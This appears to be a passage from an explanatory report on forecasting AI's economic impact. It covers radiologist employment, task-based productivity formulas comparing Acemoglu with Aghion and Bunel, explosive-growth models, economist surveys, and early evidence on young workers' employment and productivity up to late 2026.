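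Even a correct forecast that a technology will be widely used doesn't show that it will bring benefits. The FDA approved an earlier kind of software for reading mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying doctors $7 extra per scan to use it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. But when researchers compared 43 clinics, those that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

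Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has risen about 10% in ten years, and that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

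AI may still have affected employment. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage also increased demand, and nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI. But AI's effect was too small to justify Hinton's advice. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2016 would have finished as the shortage was growing.

A short calculation helps explain why faster reading hasn't made radiologists redundant. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. In the RADAR test, AI cut reading time by 30.7%. If every radiologist had that help with every scan, it would save 0.36 × 0.307, or about 11% of working time. But cases per radiologist rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With 25% more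 cases and 11% less time on each, total work would rise by about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the 36%. For radiologists who work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans, the same figures would mean 13% less work. Cheaper or faster scans can also increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became nearly twice as productive on CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured patient in the US rose by 60%.

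In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI. This explanation fits his prediction but not his advice, which made sense only if reading images was most of the job. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he expected AI to become capable of replacing "many, many jobs" in 2026. That is also a claim about capability, so it can't be tested with employment figures alone.

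Gans argues that the survival of radiologists should reassure people in other jobs, because radiology seemed especially easy to automate. But Medicare's payment rule protects radiologists. Programmers, translators and other workers without such a rule may have much less time to adapt, and even radiologists could lose some of their protection if Katz gets what he wants.

### Observations that would separate slow from fast spread

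Some figures should differ clearly by the end of 2028 depending on which side is right, but the number of people who have tried AI isn't one of them. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people reported using generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those used it daily.

The thresholds below are judgement calls. Anyone using them should also name a data source for each row now.

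| By the end of 2028 | Slow spread | Fast spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generative AI users who use it daily | Under 35% | Over 50% |
| Ratio of working hours with AI to hours without it | Doubles every two years or more slowly | Doubles every year or faster |
| Time large companies take from pilot to full use | Nine months or more, as in 2025 | Under three months |
| Radiology scans that Medicare pays for without a doctor's final read | None, or a few narrow uses | Routine for a common scan, such as a chest X-ray |

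The share of working hours in which people use AI is probably the most informative measure. Starting from 5%, that share would reach about 17% after two years if the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it doubled every year, but only 9.5% if the ratio took two years to double. A survey can detect that difference. The rows may also show different trends. If daily use jumps while Medicare keeps its rule, forecasters will need one curve for office work and another for hospitals.

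The time from pilot to full use also bears on the argument about self-improving AI. If AI companies keep speeding up their own research but their customers still need nine months to put each new system to work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. If that time shrinks with each generation of models, the AI Futures Project will have the better case.

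## Calculating the economic effect after ten years

Once a forecaster has estimated what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will use it, a short formula turns those estimates into an effect on the economy. Economists have relied on it heavily since 2024, and their answers differ by a factor of ten or more. It gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain:

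TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating in the period × average cost saving

### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, and $20 of that goes on tasks that AI could do or speed up. AI pays for itself on 23% of those tasks by value, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, or $2.46, and AI cuts that labour cost by 27%, or 66 cents. The economy can now produce the same output for $99.34. If it uses the savings to produce more, output rises by about 0.66%.

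In symbols, let *ω* be a task's share of total costs and *c* the fraction by which AI cuts its cost. The gain is the sum of *ω* × *c* over all tasks. Nobody has figures for every task, so economists use averages:

TFP gain ≈ *e* × *p* × *l* × *w*

Here *e* is the share of tasks exposed to AI, *p* the share of those worth automating, *l* the saving on labour and *w* labour's share of the cost. The average cost saving is *l* × *w*. Hulten's theorem (1978) justifies adding up savings this way for small changes in an efficient economy, where the way people then rearrange their work and spending has little further effect on the total.

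The example uses the figures that Acemoglu (2025) used for his ten-year forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024. With a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5%, the formula gives 0.71%, which people also often quote as his forecast.

### The same formula with a tenfold larger answer

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the formula and got 6.8% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations.

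| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed, by value | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the difference between the two forecasts. Changing only exposure in Acemoglu's calculation raises his result to 2.0%, changing only the share worth automating raises it to 1.4%, and changing only the saving raises it to 1.0%. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, exposure accounts for 47% of the difference, the share worth automating for 33% and the saving for 17%.

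Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a study that counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel chose a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, who used the abilities that jobs require to estimate exposure at about 60% for the United States. That study didn't weight tasks by their value, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed tasks weren't concentrated in a few sectors.

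Both forecasts base the share of tasks worth automating on computer vision research, which found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Some increase is more realistic than none, although computer vision may be a poor guide to language models.

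The savings estimates come from a handful of trials. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain among customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for the customer service staff, whose gain had grown after the first months. They also included the 56% speed-up from the GitHub trial, which Acemoglu had excluded because its task was too narrow.

The 40% average saving in Aghion and Bunel's estimate is probably too high. All three trials tested work that suits language models, and there is little reason to expect equally large savings across three fifths of the economy, so a forecaster who uses the broader measure of exposure should lower the average. Productivity gains also need to be converted into cost savings, because someone who produces 40% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 29%. Using 29% lowers Aghion and Bunel's total from 6.8% to 4.9%.

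They recalculated the result with the lowest and then the highest plausible value of every input, which gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. As a check, they looked at earlier technologies. US labour productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year to 2.2% during the computer and internet boom of 1996–2007, and European growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% when electricity spread in the 1920s. An AI boom of the same size would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This comparison doesn't depend on estimates of exposure, but it assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as those technologies did.

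### Updating one input

Both calculations use evidence about the AI models of 2023 and early 2024. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low growth estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, although the forecasts cover a decade in which much better models will appear.

Acemoglu's exposure and profitability figures multiply to 4.6%, which is the share of tasks, by value, that he expected AI to affect by about 2034. According to the estimate that Karger and colleagues gave their panel, Americans were already using generative AI in 3.35% of working hours in 2024. The panel's median economist expected 10.1% by 2030. Putting 10.1% in place of 4.6% and leaving the rest alone gives

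0.101 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 1.5%,

which is more than twice Acemoglu's result and comes four years earlier. It may be too high for 2030, because AI doesn't speed up everything a person does in an hour when they use it. But Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low for 2034.

A forecaster could instead start from records of how people use AI. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's result with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which is based on use of its model Claude. People choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the data probably overrepresent tasks where it helps most. Anthropic also benefits from a high figure.

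### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Some forecasters publish the total gain by a certain date, while others publish an addition to yearly growth. Adding *g* to growth each year for ten years raises the level by (1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1, so 0.7 percentage points a year becomes a total gain of 7.2%.

Confusing a total gain with an annual one causes large errors. Karger and colleagues report that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise productivity and output by a total of 1.5% by 2035. Goldman Sachs forecasts a gain of about 1.5 percentage points every year. Korinek and colleagues list a Penn Wharton estimate as being about the same size as Goldman's. The paper they cite has an extra author, so they may mean a different estimate, but if it's the same one, they have overstated it about tenfold.

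Forecasts also differ in what they measure. Goldman's forecast covers labour productivity, or output per worker, which usually grows faster than TFP because workers also get more equipment. In Korinek and colleagues' model of the US economy without AI, TFP grows by 1% a year and output per worker by 1.67%. Multiplying a labour productivity figure by 0.6 therefore gives a rough TFP equivalent.

OECD economists estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth, according to Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025). Three of them, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), later added up projections for 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points.

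| Forecast | As published | TFP, points a year | TFP after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD economists, 2025 | 0.3–0.7 points a year | 0.3–0.7 | 3.0–7.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 0.9 | Up to 9.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year of labour productivity | About 0.9 | About 9% |

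After the conversion, Goldman's forecast is about the same as the OECD economists' highest forecast. A wide gap remains between those two and the forecasts by Acemoglu and Penn Wharton.

The 0.6 rule works only if AI leaves the division of income between workers and owners of capital roughly unchanged. If machines take over whole tasks, businesses need many more machines, and output can rise much more than TFP. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in them, and the cost of that work falls by about a third. Korinek and colleagues chose these assumptions to illustrate the scenario and attach no probability to it. In the scenario, TFP rises by about 3% but GDP rises by 8.3%, so a GDP forecast also needs an estimate of investment.

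### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on tasks people already did in the starting year. A new task has a zero share of that year's costs, so the formula gives it no value, even if it leads to a new medicine or industry. The formula also misses most of what AI does for people at home, since GDP doesn't count unpaid work.

Estimates based on investment instead of tasks may capture some of this. In a talk advertised by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel estimated that AI would add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. He extrapolated from how fast investment in software, data and similar assets had grown in the past and how much that investment had contributed to growth.

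An estimate based on a single cost saving also leaves out later improvements in the machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms hand a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by what they estimate is at least 3 percentage points a year. At 3 points, a task that a machine takes over today would cost about 26% less in ten years than if people had kept doing it. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but the saving would keep growing after the tenth year.

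Automated research could matter more than either of these. Cheaper production raises the level of output, but the boost to growth ends once everyone has adopted the technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of such an invention and contrasts it with technologies that raise growth for longer, such as the microscope, which helped people make further discoveries. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to help with discoveries too, so they call their estimate a lower bound. But they also say it could be too high, because the few large companies that control much of the computing power and data AI needs could keep out new competitors.

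Tasks that AI can't do limit the total gain. Most work needs several tasks together, so making one of them very cheap helps only until the others hold everything up. Korinek and colleagues represent this by assuming that when a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, people use only about 5% more of it. In a simplified economy with that property, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*√*c*)²,

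where *s* is the share of costs that the improved tasks start with and *c* is their new cost as a fraction of the old one. Suppose AI improves tasks that make up 20% of costs. If they become a hundred times cheaper, output rises by 49%. If they become a thousand times cheaper, it rises by 54%, and even if they cost nothing, it rises by only 56%. Beyond a certain point, better AI adds very little unless it also learns to do more kinds of task.

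### Models of explosive growth

In a few models, AI eventually does every task, so no unautomated task slows the rest. Karger and colleagues summarise a 2023 review of such models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. If machines can do both production and research, higher output funds more machines and research, which raise output again, and growth keeps accelerating.

In a simple version, output equals *A* × *K*, where *A* is the stock of ideas and *K* is the number of machines. No workers appear in the equation because machines have replaced them. If people invest a fixed share *s* of output in new machines, the number of machines grows at the rate *s* × *A*, so doubling the stock of ideas doubles the growth rate. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there aren't enough people to work with the machines, and this keeps growth fairly steady.

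The acceleration can be extreme. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite after 40 years, so the model must fail before then. Forecasters usually use "explosive growth" to mean a more modest rate of around 30% a year, which doubles an economy in less than three years.

In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of it at about 50% by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Because the forecast is conditional and runs to 2100, it gives no probability for the next ten years.

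An important objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that discoveries become harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that 1% more research eventually adds only 0.35% to the stock of ideas. If output and research spending then also rise by 0.35%, the next round adds about 0.12%, and the gains keep shrinking. Growth would become explosive only if each round added more than the last, which could happen if the extra output also went into machines that replaced workers. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of this feedback and describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound. Even in their extreme scenario, that effect adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical work.

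Economists on the panel told Karger and colleagues that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation, physical limits and difficulties in making AI do what people want could all prevent explosive growth. Moneywise reports that economists at the Dallas Fed see little empirical evidence for giving much weight to extreme scenarios. That fairly describes the data so far, but the models predict an acceleration only after AI can replace most labour, so they can't be tested on today's data.

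The objections about construction and harder discoveries are much stronger for 2036 than for 2100. But growth could be very fast for a few years even without any feedback from research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, almost entirely because AI spreads quickly through existing cognitive work.

### What five groups expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about these possibilities from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey took participants eight hours on average. It also covered superforecasters, members of the public, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, and most results combine the last two groups as "AI experts". The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known names. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and region,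 but this changed the main results little.

Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, much like those in LEAP. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can review scientific literature as well as a good doctoral student. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. As in LEAP, they were partly forecasting a panel's verdict.

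The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly US growth, first overall and then on the assumption that AI progress is rapid.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

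Even with rapid AI progress, the economists forecast growth below the 4.06% average that the United States achieved between 1951 and 1973. That growth would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than under their overall forecast. No group's median forecast was close to 30% growth. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey prominently displayed historical data.

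It may seem strange that AI could outperform people at most tasks and add so little to growth. The task formula helps to explain what the economists might have in mind. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for TFP growth is 2.0% a year up to 2030, compared with about 1% recently, which adds up to roughly 5% over five years. They expect people to use generative AI in 24.2% of working hours by then, about 21 points more than in 2024. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, a 40% saving in those extra hours gives

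0.21 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 5%.

So their forecast is consistent with large savings wherever people use AI, and its growth figure is low because they expect most work to still be done without AI in 2030. The medians come from separate questions, so this is only a rough check.

### Combining conditional forecasts

Each growth figure for the rapid scenario is a conditional forecast. To turn a set of them into an overall forecast, multiply each by the probability of its condition and add the results. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress:

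0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%

This is almost exactly the 2.5% they gave as their overall forecast. The rule strictly applies to averages, and these are medians, but a large mismatch would have suggested that people had answered inconsistently. Karger and colleagues checked for this and asked respondents to reconsider conflicting answers, which partly explains the close match.

Subtracting one conditional forecast from another gives an estimate of AI's effect. For 2050, the economists expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work if AI progress is slow, and 55.0% if it is rapid. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. However, a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not cause the whole difference.

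Readers who disagree with the economists can substitute their own numbers. Someone who accepts the growth figures but sets the probabilities at 10% for slow, 30% for moderate and 60% for rapid gets a forecast of 2.96%. Someone who accepts the probabilities but expects growth of 10% in the rapid scenario gets 3.40%. Changing the assumed effect of powerful AI therefore moves the forecast more than making powerful AI much more likely.

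Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided the variance of the economists' 2030 growth forecasts into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 4.9% came from each economist expecting different growth in different scenarios.
- 0.3% was disagreement connected with how likely the scenarios are.

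Disagreement about effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about capability, but most of the variance came from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. In the rapid scenario alone, their median range was 1.2% to 5.5% growth, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

Some of the disagreement about economic effects may come from different assumptions about how capable AI will be. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that only just qualifies while another imagined something far more powerful. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the disagreement, because the written explanations showed fairly similar interpretations of the scenario.

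The result also depends on whose forecasts they analysed. Someone who expects 10% growth in the rapid scenario would forecast 3.4% growth overall if they gave that scenario a 14% chance, but 7.0% if they gave it a 60% chance. The median economist expects only 3.3% growth even in the rapid scenario, so changing its probability makes little difference to their overall forecast. Cunningham's argument that people disagree mainly about capability may therefore be right for those who already think powerful AI would transform the economy, even though it doesn't fit these economists.

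## Checking a forecast against results so far

A forecaster can find out that a ten-year forecast is going wrong before the ten years are up. The forecaster chooses an indicator that should already have changed if the forecast is right, works out how much it should have changed by now, and estimates how much of the actual change AI caused.

### Where the forecast should be by now

Suppose someone predicts that AI will raise output per hour by 9% in ten years. Steady progress would bring a gain of 2.7% after three years. But if the gain is proportional to adoption, and adoption follows an S-curve, most of the gain comes in the later years. The last column below uses the earlier example of such a curve, which starts at 1% of potential users and has a doubling time of 18 months.

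| Years after the start | Gain with steady progress | Gain on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

A gain of 0.7% after three years would be far off the steady path but exactly on the S-curve. Forecasters should therefore publish the expected path with the forecast, because anyone can later draw a curve through the latest figure.

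National statistics are too noisy to check the first few years of such a forecast. An error of 0.2 percentage points a year in the assumed growth without AI adds up to 0.6 points after three years, almost as much as the forecast effect of AI. Hours of AI use, or hiring in particular jobs, give an earlier signal.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't helps to separate AI's effect on employment from other influences. If employment grows by 3% at the adopters and by 5% at the other firms, the estimated effect is −2 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A recession that hits both groups equally cancels out, but the estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

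### The US economy in late 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve reviewed the evidence. They published the paper in November but had completed most of the analysis in June.

Carollo and colleagues found the clearest effects in investment and prices. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply and will probably rise further. Prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to raise headline inflation. Adoption is growing quickly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

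In its newest figures, from November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Korinek and colleagues' model has output per worker growing by about 1.7% a year without AI. The 0.4-point difference needs an explanation other than AI, because productivity growth picked up before generative AI spread.

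In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The two results are compatible. If those uses made up 1% of all work, a 30% gain in them would raise total output by only about 0.3%.

### What executives have seen and what they expect

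For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but the executives used it for only about 1.5 hours a week. Of the executives, 89% had seen no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% had seen no effect on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

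The executives did not supply those percentages. They chose among five answers, and the researchers counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one (over 5%) as 7.5%. About 25% of executives expected a small productivity gain and 12% a large one:

0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 = 1.5%

Subtracting the few expected losses brings this down to about 1.4%. If the large gains averaged 15%, the same answers would imply about 2.3%.

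Converted the same way, the gain over the past three years was 0.29%, so the executives expect a gain about five times as large over the next three. The US and British panels have a good record of forecasting their own sales and employment a year ahead, but nobody has yet been able to check their forecasts about AI. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year, and by the end of 2028 its question about the past three years will cover almost exactly the forecast period, which should make a check possible.

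Another survey, of nearly 750 US executives, produced much higher figures (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The executives reported that AI raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 alone and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The economist Brent Meyer worked on both surveys, so rival schools of thought are unlikely to explain the difference. Question wording and the choice of firms are more likely causes, and putting both sets of questions to the same executives would show which matters more. The same team's later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), adds that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive.

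Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys. In *Firm Data on AI*, 78% of the US firms surveyed used AI, while a Census Bureau survey put the share at 18% in December 2025. A forecaster tracking adoption should use the same survey throughout, since switching from the Census figure to the other would make adoption appear to increase fourfold.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI has affected employment is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment at the same firms from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

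Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. With data up to July 2025, the shortfall had been 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, so the cause is less likely to be something that affects everyone in an exposed occupation. The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from young people leaving or losing jobs at a higher rate. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

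Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a description of what happened, not an estimate of what AI caused, and they report several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and part of the later decline reversed that boom. By late 2022, however, the boom had already unwound, and the decline continued for more than three years.
- Exposed jobs tend to require a degree. Comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the shortfall is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for education. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
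- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between those two groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services.

The 19% may also count some people twice. A graduate who takes a less exposed job after failing to find work as a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 highly exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with others that didn't. By December 2024, the average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in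 exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots weren't responsible for the decline.

If AI use were replacing young workers, their employment should fall most where employers use AI most, so the Danish result is evidence against AI as the main cause up to 2024. It isn't conclusive, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where employers did nothing to promote them, which weakens the comparison. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. And adopters might win customers from their rivals, so that jobs disappear at firms that don't use AI. The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data and don't cover the spread of AI agents, but this can't explain the whole disagreement, since most of the American shortfall had appeared by July 2025.

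Yale's Budget Lab looks at the whole US workforce. Its first report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

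A measure of the whole workforce could easily miss the shortfall in the payroll records. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those people is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or 1.1% of all workers. The Yale finding therefore rules out mass displacement, but not a large employment shortfall in a small group.

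Two more studies from autumn 2026 compare unemployment rates, and their results also differ. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to comparison groups.

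| Study | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters in exposed occupations | No average effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab | All US workers, by exposure, over time | No clear effect |
| Kaymak | US workers in more and less exposed occupations | Unemployment rose more in exposed ones |
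| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant relative rise |

Some of these results are compatible. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Graduates could therefore find it harder to enter exposed occupations but still find work elsewhere. Fewer young people are probably getting into these occupations, but it is much less certain that AI is the reason.

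The most useful records would link each firm's AI use to its hiring, by age and occupation, and continue past 2024. ADP's data can't provide this link because the firms are anonymous. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which help detect layoffs. But people who have never had a job generally can't claim, so the tracker would miss many graduates who were never hired.

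These figures can already be used to check one well-known prediction. In 2025, as Humlum and Vestergaard report, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. To halve in five years, those jobs would have to decline by about 13% a year. The ADP measure, an imperfect stand-in, fell by about 5% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 85% to 81% of the level that would have kept pace. Even if AI caused the whole drop, it was less than half the required rate.

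Unemployment is far below the predicted range. Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that it fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. A low unemployment rate can hide weak hiring, and Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing in hiring. Amodei's prediction is behind schedule on both measures, but that would be expected at this stage if AI's effects followed an S-curve, and the prediction runs until 2030.

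### Data centres and free services

Spending on data centres can make AI look economically successful before anyone benefits from using it. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes investment, so a new data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if it later stands empty.

The direct effect of data-centre spending on GDP growth doesn't depend on how useful the AI is. For example, companies in a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion might raise their spending on data centres from $10 billion to $20 billion a year and import half of what they buy. GDP excludes imports, so the extra spending would add $5 billion, or 0.5 percentage points of growth. If spending then stayed at $20 billion, it would add nothing to the next year's growth. If it fell back to $10 billion, it would take 0.5 points away.

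A forecaster who predicted gains from using AI shouldn't count GDP growth from construction as a success. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better measure for that prediction because it excludes the contribution of extra equipment. A forecaster who predicted only higher GDP can count the construction, provided the forecast also allows for the slowdown when it ends.

Free services cause the opposite error. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200, GDP falls by $200 even if the advice is just as good. Researchers can estimate the benefit that GDP leaves out by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots for a month. Such an estimate can support a forecast about living standards, but not one about GDP.

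The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis had to infer its effects from industry data. The results of their main model suggest that AI raises productivity and is associated with a shift towards younger workers, although the payroll records might lead one to expect a shift away from them. These results became less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

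### Whether anyone can test the J-curve

In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson (who later co-wrote the payroll study), Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson published a theory of why a useful technology may at first seem to lower productivity. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. The firm asks ten of them to spend a year training colleagues, tidying records and rewriting procedures so that everyone can use AI. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees have produced something valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output, as they would a new building. If they added its $1 million cost to the firm's output, measured productivity would not fall.

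The next year the ten workers return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise output to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, although it is only 15% higher than at the start. The statistics therefore understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it afterwards.

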